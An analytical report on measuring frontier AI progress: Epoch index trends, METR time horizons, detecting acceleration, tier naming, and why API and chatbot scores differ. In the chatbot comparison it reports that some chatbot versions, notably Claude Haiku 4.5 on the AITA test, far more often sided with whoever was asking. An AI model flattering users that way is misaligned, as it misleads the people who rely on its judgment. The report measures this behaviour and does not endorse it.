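The date of the bend doesn't rule out reasoning models as its cause, even though the latest date in its interval, 19 August 2024, comes before the first reasoning model. Suppose the only change came in September 2024, when reasoning models jumped ahead and then improved faster. A bent line can't include a jump, so it has to steepen earlier to reach the later scores. Epoch's two separate lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, seven months before o1-mini. A bend in the spring of 2024 is therefore roughly what this method would find even if nothing changed until September.

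The non-reasoning models offer better evidence that progress sped up before reasoning models arrived. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, the frontier gained 3.5 points in 16 weeks, or about 11 points a year. If that was the rate before o1-mini, then o1-mini was only four or five months ahead of the trend. The uncertainty on Claude 3 Opus's score is larger than the whole gain, so this is a hint at best. But it is consistent with the pace picking up in early 2024 and reasoning models then adding a smaller jump.

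The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also less clear than the two lines suggest. Epoch AI counts every model up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. Epoch points out that, within the same few months, developers spent more computing power on each answer, relied more heavily on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), and had models write out their reasoning before answering. Some of these changes may have improved models in both groups.

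The two descriptions give nearly the same pace since late 2024, so either works for estimating how fast the frontier is moving. They differ on how the speed-up happened. If one new method delivered nine months of progress almost at once, another could do the same with little warning, whereas if the pace rose gradually for several reasons, there would be more time to see the next change coming.

### Whether other measures sped up too

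In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration on four measures, using eight kinds of curve that ranged from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the following months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. This is a harder test than fitting past data, because a flexible curve can match the past closely and still predict badly.

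Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index Epoch built from several mathematics tests. Across those three, two separate lines gave the best predictions, with a one-off jump and then a rate two to three times as high for reasoning models. Some steadily accelerating curves predicted each measure nearly as well, so the study couldn't determine the exact rate.

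Epoch also checked whether the speed-up appeared only because developers were releasing models more often. With more releases, each new record appears sooner, which can look like faster progress. Epoch got broadly the same result when it repeated the analysis on the main numbered releases alone, and again on a frontier it had filled in day by day between records.

The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. A single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real change in the trend.

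The three positive results aren't independent. The ECI includes some of the same mathematics tests as Epoch's mathematics index, and METR's tasks are mostly software. Programs can check answers in both subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in work that can't be checked this way. The results therefore support the claim that progress sped up in mathematics and programming, but are much weaker evidence for areas such as legal advice or writing quality.

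### METR's doubling times

According to Ho and colleagues, METR found signs that the doubling time of its time horizon fell from 7 months to 4 in 2024, which makes progress 75% faster. Epoch fitted a line with a bend to the same measure and found a speed-up of only 40%, starting in October 2024.

The individual horizons show why such estimates vary. In the data behind Epoch's bent line, GPT-4 has a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, o1-preview has 22 minutes in September 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 has 289 minutes in November 2025. The doubling time is about 8.8 months between the first two models and 3.9 months between the last two. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out five days before Claude Opus 4.5, has a horizon of 162 minutes. Using that model as the end point instead lengthens the recent doubling time by more than a month, to 5.0 months.

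These data also give some reason to doubt that reasoning models arrived with a jump. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model, had a horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024. If the horizon doubled every 7 months, o1-preview should have reached 24 or 25 minutes three months later, slightly more than the 22 minutes it did reach. The intervals are wide, from 9 to 34 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 12 to 41 for o1-preview, and METR's tasks differ from the benchmarks on which o1-mini did so well. Still, METR's numbers alone would not have looked unusual in September 2024. The faster pace became visible over the following year.

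METR's measure has since become much less useful for spotting jumps. Claude Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5 and gained 1.3 doublings. A doubling time of 4 months predicts 0.6, so the model was nearly three months ahead of the trend, but the interval around that estimate runs from two months behind to a year ahead. Stronger models have reached the ceiling of METR's tasks, and a large jump would now be hard to tell from an ordinary step.

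### How soon a speed-up would show

All these findings came well after the periods they describe. Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method could detect a new acceleration, using simulated data in which they knew the answer.

In one version, the researchers simulated about 600 models and 30 benchmarks dated between 2020 and 2030. The models' capability rose steadily until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while the benchmarks got harder at a constant pace. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, dropped scores very close to 0% or 100%, estimated the models' capabilities from the rest, and fitted a bent line to the frontier. They counted an acceleration as detected if the line became steep enough after the bend.

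With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months when all models accelerated. Larger accelerations hardly shortened the delay, while noise had a much greater effect. Raising noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up, but this had a smaller effect than noise.

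The same method also raised many false alarms. On data with no acceleration at all, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. Suppose there is a 10% chance that progress has just doubled in speed, and that the method catches 90% of real cases. After an alarm, the chance of a real doubling would be

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{0.1\times 0.9+0.9\times 0.38}\approx 21\%.$$

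A real doubling is twice as likely after an alarm, but four out of five alarms would still be false. At the lowest false-alarm rate, 14%, the chance of a real doubling after an alarm would be 42%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to prompt further investigation, and suggest that better statistical tools could reduce the errors.

The figure of two to three months may also be optimistic. In the simulation, scores followed the same S-curve that the researchers then used to analyse them, and benchmarks kept getting harder on schedule regardless of how quickly the models improved. If real models suddenly improved, many tests would saturate at once, and researchers could learn little from new scores until someone built harder tests.

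When Ho and colleagues applied their method to real data, they found a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. This was just below the threshold of 2 they had set for an alarm. When they added models from before 2023, the speed-up fell to about 1.7 times. The result agrees with Epoch's bent line but is hardly independent evidence for it, because it comes from an earlier version of the same index.

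### Gradual or sudden

People argued about whether AI progress is smooth long before there was an index to measure it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is the best-known defender of the gradual view. He argues that if an AI system would be enormously useful, a slightly worse one would also be very useful, and with so many people trying to build it, someone will have built the worse one first. Progress that is gradual in this sense can still be extremely fast. In 2018 he predicted that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

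Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects sharper jumps. His favourite example is human evolution. Human brains are built much like larger chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have gone to the moon. He thinks AI could cross a similar threshold, perhaps when it becomes good at improving itself. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, he argued that smooth curves for quantities such as loss are little help in predicting when an important new ability will appear.

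The ECI since September 2024 looks the way Christiano would expect, with thirteen records in a row close to a straight line. This is also consistent with Yudkowsky's view, because an average over dozens of tests can hide a sudden gain on any one of them, and his main prediction is about systems more capable than any on the chart. Since the chart doesn't include such systems, its steady trend is weak evidence about what happens once AI systems do most AI research.

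Christiano and Yudkowsky put numbers on one of their disagreements in early 2022. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be good enough to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores. This favours Yudkowsky, but only modestly, because he also thought it was unlikely.

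Similar disagreements have continued over individual models. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, concluded in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model was "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities", although it does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. On the ECI, the same model was about a month ahead of the trend. ARC-AGI-3 asks a model to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game without instructions, and ARC Prize found that the results were almost all-or-nothing. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even in games they could finish. As the previous section explained, a test like this can produce a steep rise from a moderate improvement. Astra's score also depended heavily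 on the harness. ARC Prize's description fits its own test better than it fits the frontier as a whole.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised exaggerated claims about AI, argued by contrast that Claude Mythos was close to the existing trend. Epoch's September table has no score for Mythos, so we can't check this directly against the ECI. But Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released two months after announcing Mythos, was half a point above the trend line, which makes Marcus's claim plausible.

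Claude Mythos Preview had large effects even though it was close to the trend. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Bogaart and colleagues report that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos. Some of that spike may be a backlog, because Anthropic's partners had been using the model to find and fix bugs before its public release. Even so, the people who had to install those fixes faced a sudden change in their workload.

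## What a tier name such as Pro or Ultra refers to

Developers use one tier name, such as Pro or Ultra, for several models, and sometimes for a setting of a model they already sell under another name. The resulting differences in score can be larger than the step between two generations. This hardly matters for the frontier trend, which depends only on the best score at each date, but it matters much more to someone comparing Ultra with Pro, or this year's Flash with last year's Pro.

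### Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra

Google announced Gemini 1.0 in December 2023 in three sizes. The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), describes Ultra as the most capable, Pro as a cheaper and faster model for wide use, and Nano as a small model that runs on a user's device. Google also made two versions of the models, one for its chatbot and one for developers who use the API.

Ultra's headline result was 90.0% on MMLU, ahead of GPT-4 and just above the 89.8% that the test's creators give for human experts. But its lead over GPT-4 depended on how Google asked the questions.

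| Prompting method on MMLU | Gemini Pro | Gemini Ultra | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 71.8% | 83.7% | 70% | 86.4% |
| Single most likely answer | | 84.0% | | 84.2% |
| Majority of 32 reasoned answers | | 85.0% | | 87.3% |
| Uncertainty-routed reasoning | 79.1% | 90.0% | | 87.3% |

Ultra beat GPT-4 only with the last method, which Google had devised. The model works through each question 32 times (8 times for Pro), and the majority answer counts if enough of the attempts agree. Otherwise, the model's most likely answer without any reasoning is used. Google chose the required level of agreement for each model using a separate set of practice questions.

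GPT-4 gained about 3 points from the majority vote and nothing more from the routing. Ultra gained 1 point from the vote and another 5 from the routing, so its direct answers must have been much better than its majority answers on the questions where its attempts disagreed. If those questions made up a fifth of the test, for example, the direct answers were right 25 percentage points more often. Google used the same method on GPT-4, so the last row compares the two models fairly under that method, but it doesn't show what a customer gets by asking once.

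Ultra scored 11.9 points higher than Pro when both were given five worked examples, and 10.9 points higher when both used uncertainty routing. Comparing scores across the two methods gives a gap of 18.2 points if only Ultra uses uncertainty routing, and 4.6 points if only Pro does.

A little extra training could also change the gap between tiers. Google gave both models a hundred more training steps on web text related to HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Pro then scored 89.6% and Ultra 96.0%, compared with 84.7% and 87.8% in Google's main table. The gap grew from 3.1 points to 6.4, although the number of worked examples in the prompt also changed. Google left the higher scores out of its main table and called for better tests whose questions had not leaked.

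### An independent test of Pro

Outsiders could check Google's claims about Pro within weeks. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, December 2023) tested Pro through Google's API that month, using the same prompts for every model. Pro scored slightly lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo on all the English-language tasks, and slightly higher on translation into the languages Pro supported. The researchers couldn't test Ultra because Google had not yet released it.

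Google's table had put Pro ahead of GPT-3.5 on four of the same tests.

| Test | Google: Pro | Google: GPT-3.5 | Akter and colleagues: Pro | Akter and colleagues: GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 71.8% | 70% | 65.2% | 67.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 75.0% | 66.6% | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 57.1% | 76.4% | 78.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 74.4% |

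Pro scored 7 to 10 points lower in the independent test than in Google's. Akter and colleagues attributed the difference on MMLU to prompts. On GSM8K, Google had also taken a majority vote over 32 attempts, while the independent team used one attempt.

GPT-3.5's scores on GSM8K and HumanEval changed more than Pro's, and were 21 and 26 points higher in the independent team's tests than in Google's figures. Google's figures match those OpenAI published in March 2023, whereas the independent team tested the GPT-3.5 Turbo on sale in December and included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning in its GSM8K prompts. Google's claim that Pro beat GPT-3.5 was therefore correct for the published scores but no longer held for the models developers could choose between.

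Pro's safety filters could have lowered its scores further, but Akter and colleagues turned them off for their main results. With the filters on, Pro answered more than 95% of the questions in most MMLU subjects, but 85% of those on moral scenarios and only 28% of those on human sexuality. A tester who kept the default settings would have marked Pro down for the unanswered questions.

The ECI supports the independent result. Epoch AI gives Gemini 1.0 Pro a score of 116.93, which is between the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo's June and November 2023 snapshots (112.95 and 118.21). Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo also cost the same in December 2023, at $1 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo cost ten times as much for input and fifteen times as much for output.

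Epoch's September 2026 table has no entry for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so the ECI can't be used to measure the step from Pro to Ultra, but MMLU scores allow a rough guess. In log-odds, which undo the S-curve, the two tiers are 0.70 apart with five worked examples, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are 1.00 apart. If the GPT gap corresponds to about 10 ECI points, as estimated earlier, the Gemini gap corresponds to about 7. Ultra would then score about 124, a little below GPT-4. This guess relies on one test and the developers' own scores, so it could easily be wrong by several points.

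### Several snapshots under one name

Even a name that gives the exact generation and tier can refer to more than one model. Epoch AI scores the May 2024 snapshot of Gemini 1.5 Pro at 127.17 and the September one at 132.69. That 5.5-point gain is about twice the 2.6-point gain from the original GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The May snapshot was roughly level with GPT-4 Turbo, while the September one was the best non-reasoning model released up to then.

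Scores for the three snapshots of Gemini 2.5 Pro described earlier dipped in May 2025, though this may be measurement error because their 90% intervals all overlap. The dip still affects comparisons between tiers. Google also released several snapshots of the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Pro's lead over the Flash snapshot nearest in date was 3.8 points in the spring, 0.7 in May and 5.3 in June. The real gap probably changed much less, because each lead includes the errors in both scores.

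Votes on the Arena leaderboard showed a similar difference between two snapshots of GPT-4. When LMSYS separated their votes, the March 2023 snapshot had a rating of 1201 and the June one had 1152. That 49-point gap implies that voters would prefer the March snapshot 57% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo had a rating of 1217, so its lead over GPT-4 was 16 or 65 points, depending on the snapshot.

LMSYS wasn't sure the older model was really better. OpenAI's API had switched automatically from the March snapshot to the June one on 27 June 2023, so people had voted on the two versions at different times. The site's visitors or their requests might have changed in between, and voters had never compared the March version with models added later. LMSYS brought it back and collected about 1,000 new votes, and it still did well. The March snapshot also scores 4.3 points higher on the ECI, which makes a real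 difference more likely.

The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo did unexpectedly badly on the Arena after more than 5,000 votes, but it has the highest ECI score of the three GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots in Epoch's table. An update can make a model better at benchmarks and less popular with voters, so a claim that a newer snapshot is better may need to name a test as well as a date.

The automatic switch also affects Google's comparison with GPT-4. Google took GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU from OpenAI's published results, but collected other GPT-4 scores itself through the API in November 2023. By then the plain name "GPT-4" no longer pointed to the March snapshot. Some of the difference between the 86.4% and the 84.2% in Google's own comparison could therefore come from a different version of the model as well as a different prompt.

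### One version number, different products

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant share a version number, but GPT-5.5 scores 158.67 on ECI and Instant scores 143.56. The 15.1-point gap is about 13 months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. Epoch's frontier trend line passed Instant's score in February 2025, more than 14 months before Instant came out. Even GPT-5.4 Nano, from March 2026, scores higher than Instant, at 146.29.

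OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced Instant on 5 May as the default model for all ChatGPT users. Developers can reach it under the name "chat-latest", which has no version number or date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) calls the other model "GPT-5.5 Thinking" to avoid confusion between the two, and notes that there is no GPT-5.4 Instant. The previous version was GPT-5.3 Instant, so this generation skipped a number.

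Some of the 15-point gap may come from the effort setting, because OpenAI runs Instant at low reasoning effort in ChatGPT. When OpenAI tested Instant at a higher effort on cybersecurity tasks, it closely matched GPT-5.4, which has an ECI score of 156.49. It still did worse than GPT-5.5, especially on long tasks, so the setting doesn't explain everything. Instant also scored below all the comparison models on a test of fixing errors in laboratory procedures. These results cover only two fields, so they don't show how Instant would score on the whole ECI at higher effort.

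Ordinary users may still have got a better model, despite the ECI gap. OpenAI reported that, in its own tests, Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult questions about subjects such as medicine and law. For someone who uses the default model, the improvement over the previous Instant is more relevant than the gap to GPT-5.5.

"Pro" means different things at OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro was a smaller model than Ultra and was trained separately. OpenAI (2026), in its safety report on GPT-5.5, describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model, run with a setting that uses more parallel computation for each answer. That setting adds 3.0 ECI points. The gap between Pro and the standard model was 0.3 points for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2 and 2.1 for GPT-5.4. This suggests that Pro has become a bigger upgrade, although each of these gaps is smaller than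 the uncertainty in the scores.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 may also be names for the same model with different safeguards. Epoch scores only Fable 5, so we can't tell from its table whether the safeguards affect the score. Gemini Pro's unanswered questions suggest that safeguards could affect scores on some subjects.

#### The o3 that nobody could buy

OpenAI used the name o3 for two models. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the preview scored 75.7% with 6 attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o had scored 5%.

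The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort, the model returned answers for only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Solving all seven would have raised its score to only 60%. At high effort, it answered just 37 puzzles, too few for a reliable score.

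OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview. The released model could process images, was tuned for chat and other products, and had less computing power available for each answer. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but did not train the released model directly on them. Because all of this changed at once, the scores don't show how much each change contributed to the drop. The December result is still good evidence of what OpenAI could achieve with that model and budget, but it is a poor estimate of what customers got under the name o3 four months later.

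### When a lower tier catches up

A tier name shows where a model ranks within its own generation, so an older model from a higher tier can be worse than a newer one from a lower tier. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash had overtaken the Gemini 1.5 Pro of a year earlier, scoring 59.3% against 29.7% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Pro also rose from Google's second-best tier in 2023 to its best in 2025, when the report called 2.5 Flash the second most capable model in the family, behind 2.5 Pro.

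Epoch's table shows how long each Pro model stayed ahead of the Flash tier.

| Pro model | ECI | First Flash model with a higher score | ECI | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 127.17 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, September 2024 | 130.36 | 4 months |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, September 2024 | 132.69 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024 | 135.16 | 2.5 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 145.84 | Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | 151.73 | 6 months |
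| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.06 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 154.43 | 6 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 154.61 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | 157.12 | 6 months |

These catch-up times are rough, because some of the score differences are tiny. Gemini 3.5 Flash was 0.18 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro in May 2026, so in practice it had caught up after three months. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored slightly lower still in July.

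We would expect such short waits when the gap between tiers is small and both tiers improve quickly. Flash gained 16.6 points between June 2025 and August 2026, or about 14 a year, the same pace as the frontier. In June 2025 it trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro by 5.3 points, a gap it would close in about four and a half months at that pace. The actual wait was longer because the September Flash snapshot fell short and the next Flash model didn't come out until December.

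A higher tier sometimes scores no better than a lower tier released on the same day. On 5 February 2025, Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro, which scored 135.63 on the ECI, and a new snapshot of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 135.80. In July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling, which scored 148.73, and Inkling-Small, which scored 150.17, on the same day. Neither difference is large enough to show that the smaller model was better, but the ECI gives no evidence that the larger one was.

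A single test can hide the difference between tiers. *Gemini 2.5* reports almost the same LiveCodeBench score for Gemini 1.5 Flash (30.3%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (29.7%). On Aider Polyglot, which tests code editing in several programming languages, Flash scored 2.8% and Pro scored 16.9%.

### What a comparison between tiers must state

A claim that one tier has caught up with another should state each model's exact snapshot, the dates, the effort setting and the price class. For an API model, the snapshot should have a dated name, not one like "chat-latest". If the developer offers no dated name, the date of the test is the best substitute.

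The test date is worth giving even for old models. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch. Two tables can therefore show different scores for the same model name and both be correct.

Whether a smaller model has caught up with a larger one can depend on the effort setting used for each. In ARC Prize's April 2025 tests, o4-mini at medium effort scored 42% on ARC-AGI-1, about the same as o3's 41% at low effort. With both at medium effort, o3 scored 11 points higher.

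Price class shows which models are realistic alternatives for a buyer. It should cover the cost of completing a task as well as the price per token, because a model with a low token price can still be expensive to run if it uses many reasoning tokens. ARC Prize began requiring every score to come with a measure of efficiency, such as cost, after it tested the o3 preview, whose two results cost an estimated $26 and $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize also reported that the o4-mini and o3 settings that tied on ARC-AGI-1 cost $0.23 and $1.22 per puzzle, respectively, on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where each solved less than 3% of the puzzles.

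## The same model name in an API, a chatbot and a leaderboard

The same dated snapshot, run at the same reasoning effort, can still score differently on two platforms because a chatbot adds software that the API doesn't include. A leaderboard may also list a different version under the same name. In January 2024, Arena voters rated one entry called Gemini Pro above the original GPT-4 and about 100 points higher than another entry called Gemini Pro.

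### One prompt, two routes

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can solve this made-up puzzle: "The wardrobe wouldn't go through the door because the ___ was too narrow. A. wardrobe, B. door." The answer is B.

When testers use the API, their program sends this text and a model's name. The tester decides whether to add instructions or tools, and can often set the reasoning effort and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. The API returns the answer as plain text.

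A chatbot puts more steps between the question and the answer than an API does. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists them. One product's input box turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so the researchers had to enter their questions without pasting. Routing software then picks a model, and its choice may depend on the user's subscription or on an experiment the developer is running. The product may add the user's saved preferences and earlier conversations. It also adds a system prompt (hidden instructions from the developer) and uses the developer's choice of temperature and reasoning effort.

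The model may then use tools such as web search, which could turn up a public benchmark question together with its answer. Safety filters can block a reply, and the product formats whatever is left and may add citations. The tester's scoring program then has to find the letter B in the final text.

Several of these layers can change the score without changing what the model can work out. For instance, if a system prompt encourages friendly conversation, the model might ask what kind of door it is, and many scoring programs would mark that as wrong.

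### Bard's 93-point lead

Google put Gemini Pro into Bard, its chatbot at the time, in December 2023. The following month, Bard reached second place on the Arena leaderboard. Synthedia's *Google Bard Gets Gemini Pro in 40 Languages* gives these ratings:

| Arena entry | Rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1249 |
| Bard (Gemini Pro) | 1215 |
| Gemini Pro (Dev API) | 1122 |
| Gemini Pro | 1114 |

The 93-point gap between Bard and the developer API means voters should prefer Bard's answer about 63% of the time, which is a large difference for two entries that share a model name. By comparison, OpenAI's raters preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70% of prompts.

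Bard also had a higher rating than both snapshots of the original GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Google releases new Bard Gemini model that is on par with GPT-4* (2024). A month earlier, Akter and colleagues had found the API's Gemini Pro slightly worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Someone could therefore have cited real results to rank "Gemini Pro" either below GPT-3.5 Turbo or above the original GPT-4.

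Chance can't explain the 93-point gap. Bard had only about 3,000 votes, but that is enough for a fairly precise rating. In an Arena table from April 2025, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, a model with 3,325 votes has a 95% confidence interval from 13 points below its rating to 10 above. Errors of that size could easily produce only the smaller gap of 8 points between the two lower Gemini Pro entries.

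One likely cause is that Bard was running a newer model. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, announced that Bard had a new member of the Gemini Pro family with the suffix "scale". He didn't explain the suffix, but The Decoder guessed that the model might be larger than the earlier Pro.

Google said in December, in *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini*, that it had also specifically tuned Bard's Gemini Pro for understanding, summarising, reasoning, coding and planning. Synthedia considers this tuning the likely reason for the gap, because Arena voters judge conversations. The API version reportedly tended to give very short answers, sometimes a single word. Such answers can be convenient for a program to read but are unlikely to win many votes.

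Bard could also search the web, which helps with questions about recent events, but search alone is a less convincing explanation for a 63% win rate. If Bard won every vote where search made a difference and half of the others, search would have to matter on 26% of prompts to produce that rate. If Bard won a more realistic 80% of the votes where search mattered, the share would have to be 43%, which seems high for a site where people also ask for poems, code and advice.

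The new model and the tuning therefore probably account for most of the lead, but we can't tell from the ratings how much each contributed. A rating for Bard's December version would help, because Google tuned that version before it introduced the "scale" model, but neither Synthedia nor The Decoder gives one.

How well the rating predicts other models' performance depends on how much each of these causes contributed to the lead. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Gemini, said it felt good that Bard had climbed so high with Gemini Pro, and suggested that the unreleased Ultra might do even better. This is reasonable if the rating reflects the underlying Pro model, but less so if much of it came from search or from tuning for conversation, since Ultra wouldn't automatically come with those. The relevant rating for a developer who wanted to call Gemini Pro from a program was 1122.

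### Seven chatbots and their APIs

In the Bard comparison, the model, the tools and the tuning all differed. Wang and colleagues at Stanford University tried to keep as much as possible constant. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, asking each question five times through the chatbot and five times through the closest matching API model.

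The researchers opened a new chat for each question, turned off memory and other personal settings, and submitted the question to the API and the chatbot within seconds of each other. They turned off tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's web search could not be turned off, so they asked the model not to use it in both the API and the chatbot.

Six of the nine benchmarks were older tests of knowledge and reasoning. Together they contain 28,659 questions, too many to run repeatedly through a chatbot, so the researchers used a published selection of the 858 most informative. The other three were BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, AA-Omniscience, which tests expert knowledge, and AITA, which tests for flattery. AITA uses pairs of posts in which someone asks whether they behaved badly in a dispute. One post in each pair reverses the roles, and a model loses the point if it tells both writers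 they did nothing wrong.

The seven systems scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.6. Every system scored higher, by between 1.9 and 4.6 points. The table shows the average scores and how closely the systems' rankings on the two routes matched, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Test | API | Chatbot | Rank correlation |
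|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.32 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 98.7% | 97.0% | 0.07 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 94.4% | 93.5% | 0.75 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 94.7% | 93.2% | 0.11 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 92.0% | 89.1% | 0.96 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 93.8% | 88.5% | 0.50 |
| BBQ | 93.3% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| AA-Omniscience | 49.9% | 46.0% | 0.96 |
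| AITA | 79.1% | 67.2% | 0.50 |

AITA contributes a lot to the overall gap, and without it the average difference falls to 2.3 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap of any system on any test, scoring 72.6% on AITA through the API and 44.2% in the chatbot. So the chatbot version was much more likely to side with whoever was asking. That matters to users, but it isn't the kind of capability people usually have in mind when they compare model generations.

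The measured gap between two models can also depend on the platform. On the unweighted average of the nine tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 3.7 points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API, but only 0.8 points higher in ChatGPT. A ChatGPT user who switched models because of the API results would have got about a fifth of the expected gain on these tests.

Much of that shortfall comes from WinoGrande, a test made up of puzzles like the one about the wardrobe. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% on it through the API and 75.0% in ChatGPT. The gap's standard error implies that single runs typically differed from the average by about 11 points, whereas randomness in the answers to 133 fixed questions should produce only about 4. Something else probably changed between runs, perhaps the routing or a setting. The researchers also rotated their runs across accounts, and their check for differences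 between accounts doesn't rule out that cause here because it used BBQ and other systems.

#### How much the rankings changed

The rank correlations average 0.52, which suggests that API rankings are a poor guide to chatbot rankings. Some systems from the same developer swapped places between the API and the chatbot. GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant on BBQ through the API, 92.8% to 91.5%, but lost to it in ChatGPT, 90.8% to 93.9%. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5 points through the API but trailed it slightly in the chatbot.

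But as Wang and colleagues point out, most of the low correlations come from tests on which all the systems had similar scores. On MMLU, the seven systems scored within about four points of one another, so a small change could reorder them. Even two sets of API runs wouldn't give exactly the same ranking on such a test.

Averaging each system's nine scores before ranking the systems gives a correlation of about 0.95. Gemini 3 Flash in its fast mode drops from second place to third, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moves into a tie with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the rest of the order stays the same. An index that combines many tests, such as the ECI, is therefore probably much less sensitive to this problem than any single benchmark.

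#### Trying to imitate the chatbot

If a known setting caused the gap, a tester could apply it through the API and reproduce the chatbot's score. Wang and colleagues tried this with published system prompts for five of the systems. The prompts may be incomplete or out of date.

Adding system prompts made the API's answers less consistent, to about the chatbots' level, but didn't close the accuracy gap. The paper reports an average gap, ignoring direction, of 6.5 points before and 6.4 after. The detailed results in its appendix average 3.8 and 4.2 instead, but support the same conclusion. For GPT-5.3 Instant on HellaSwag, the system prompt widened the gap by cutting the API score from 88.3% to 63.0%, while ChatGPT scored 91.3%.

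Changing the temperature and a related setting had no significant effect, and changing the reasoning effort mattered in only one of eight comparisons. However, the researchers varied these settings only on BBQ and HellaSwag, where the gaps were already small. Reasoning may matter more on WinoGrande, where GPT-5.4 scored 85.4% through the API with reasoning off, 8.6 points lower than with it on. Reduced reasoning in ChatGPT could therefore explain part, but not all, of the 19-point gap.

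#### Is the gap as large as a model version?

Wang and colleagues claim that switching from the API to the chatbot can "degrade performance as much as downgrading a full model version". They base this on the average gap of 4.5 points through the API between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off.

Gains and losses count the same in the 4.5 figure. The newer model scored lower on eight of the nine tests. It scored 14.4 points higher on the ninth, AITA, but its overall average was still 1.3 points lower.

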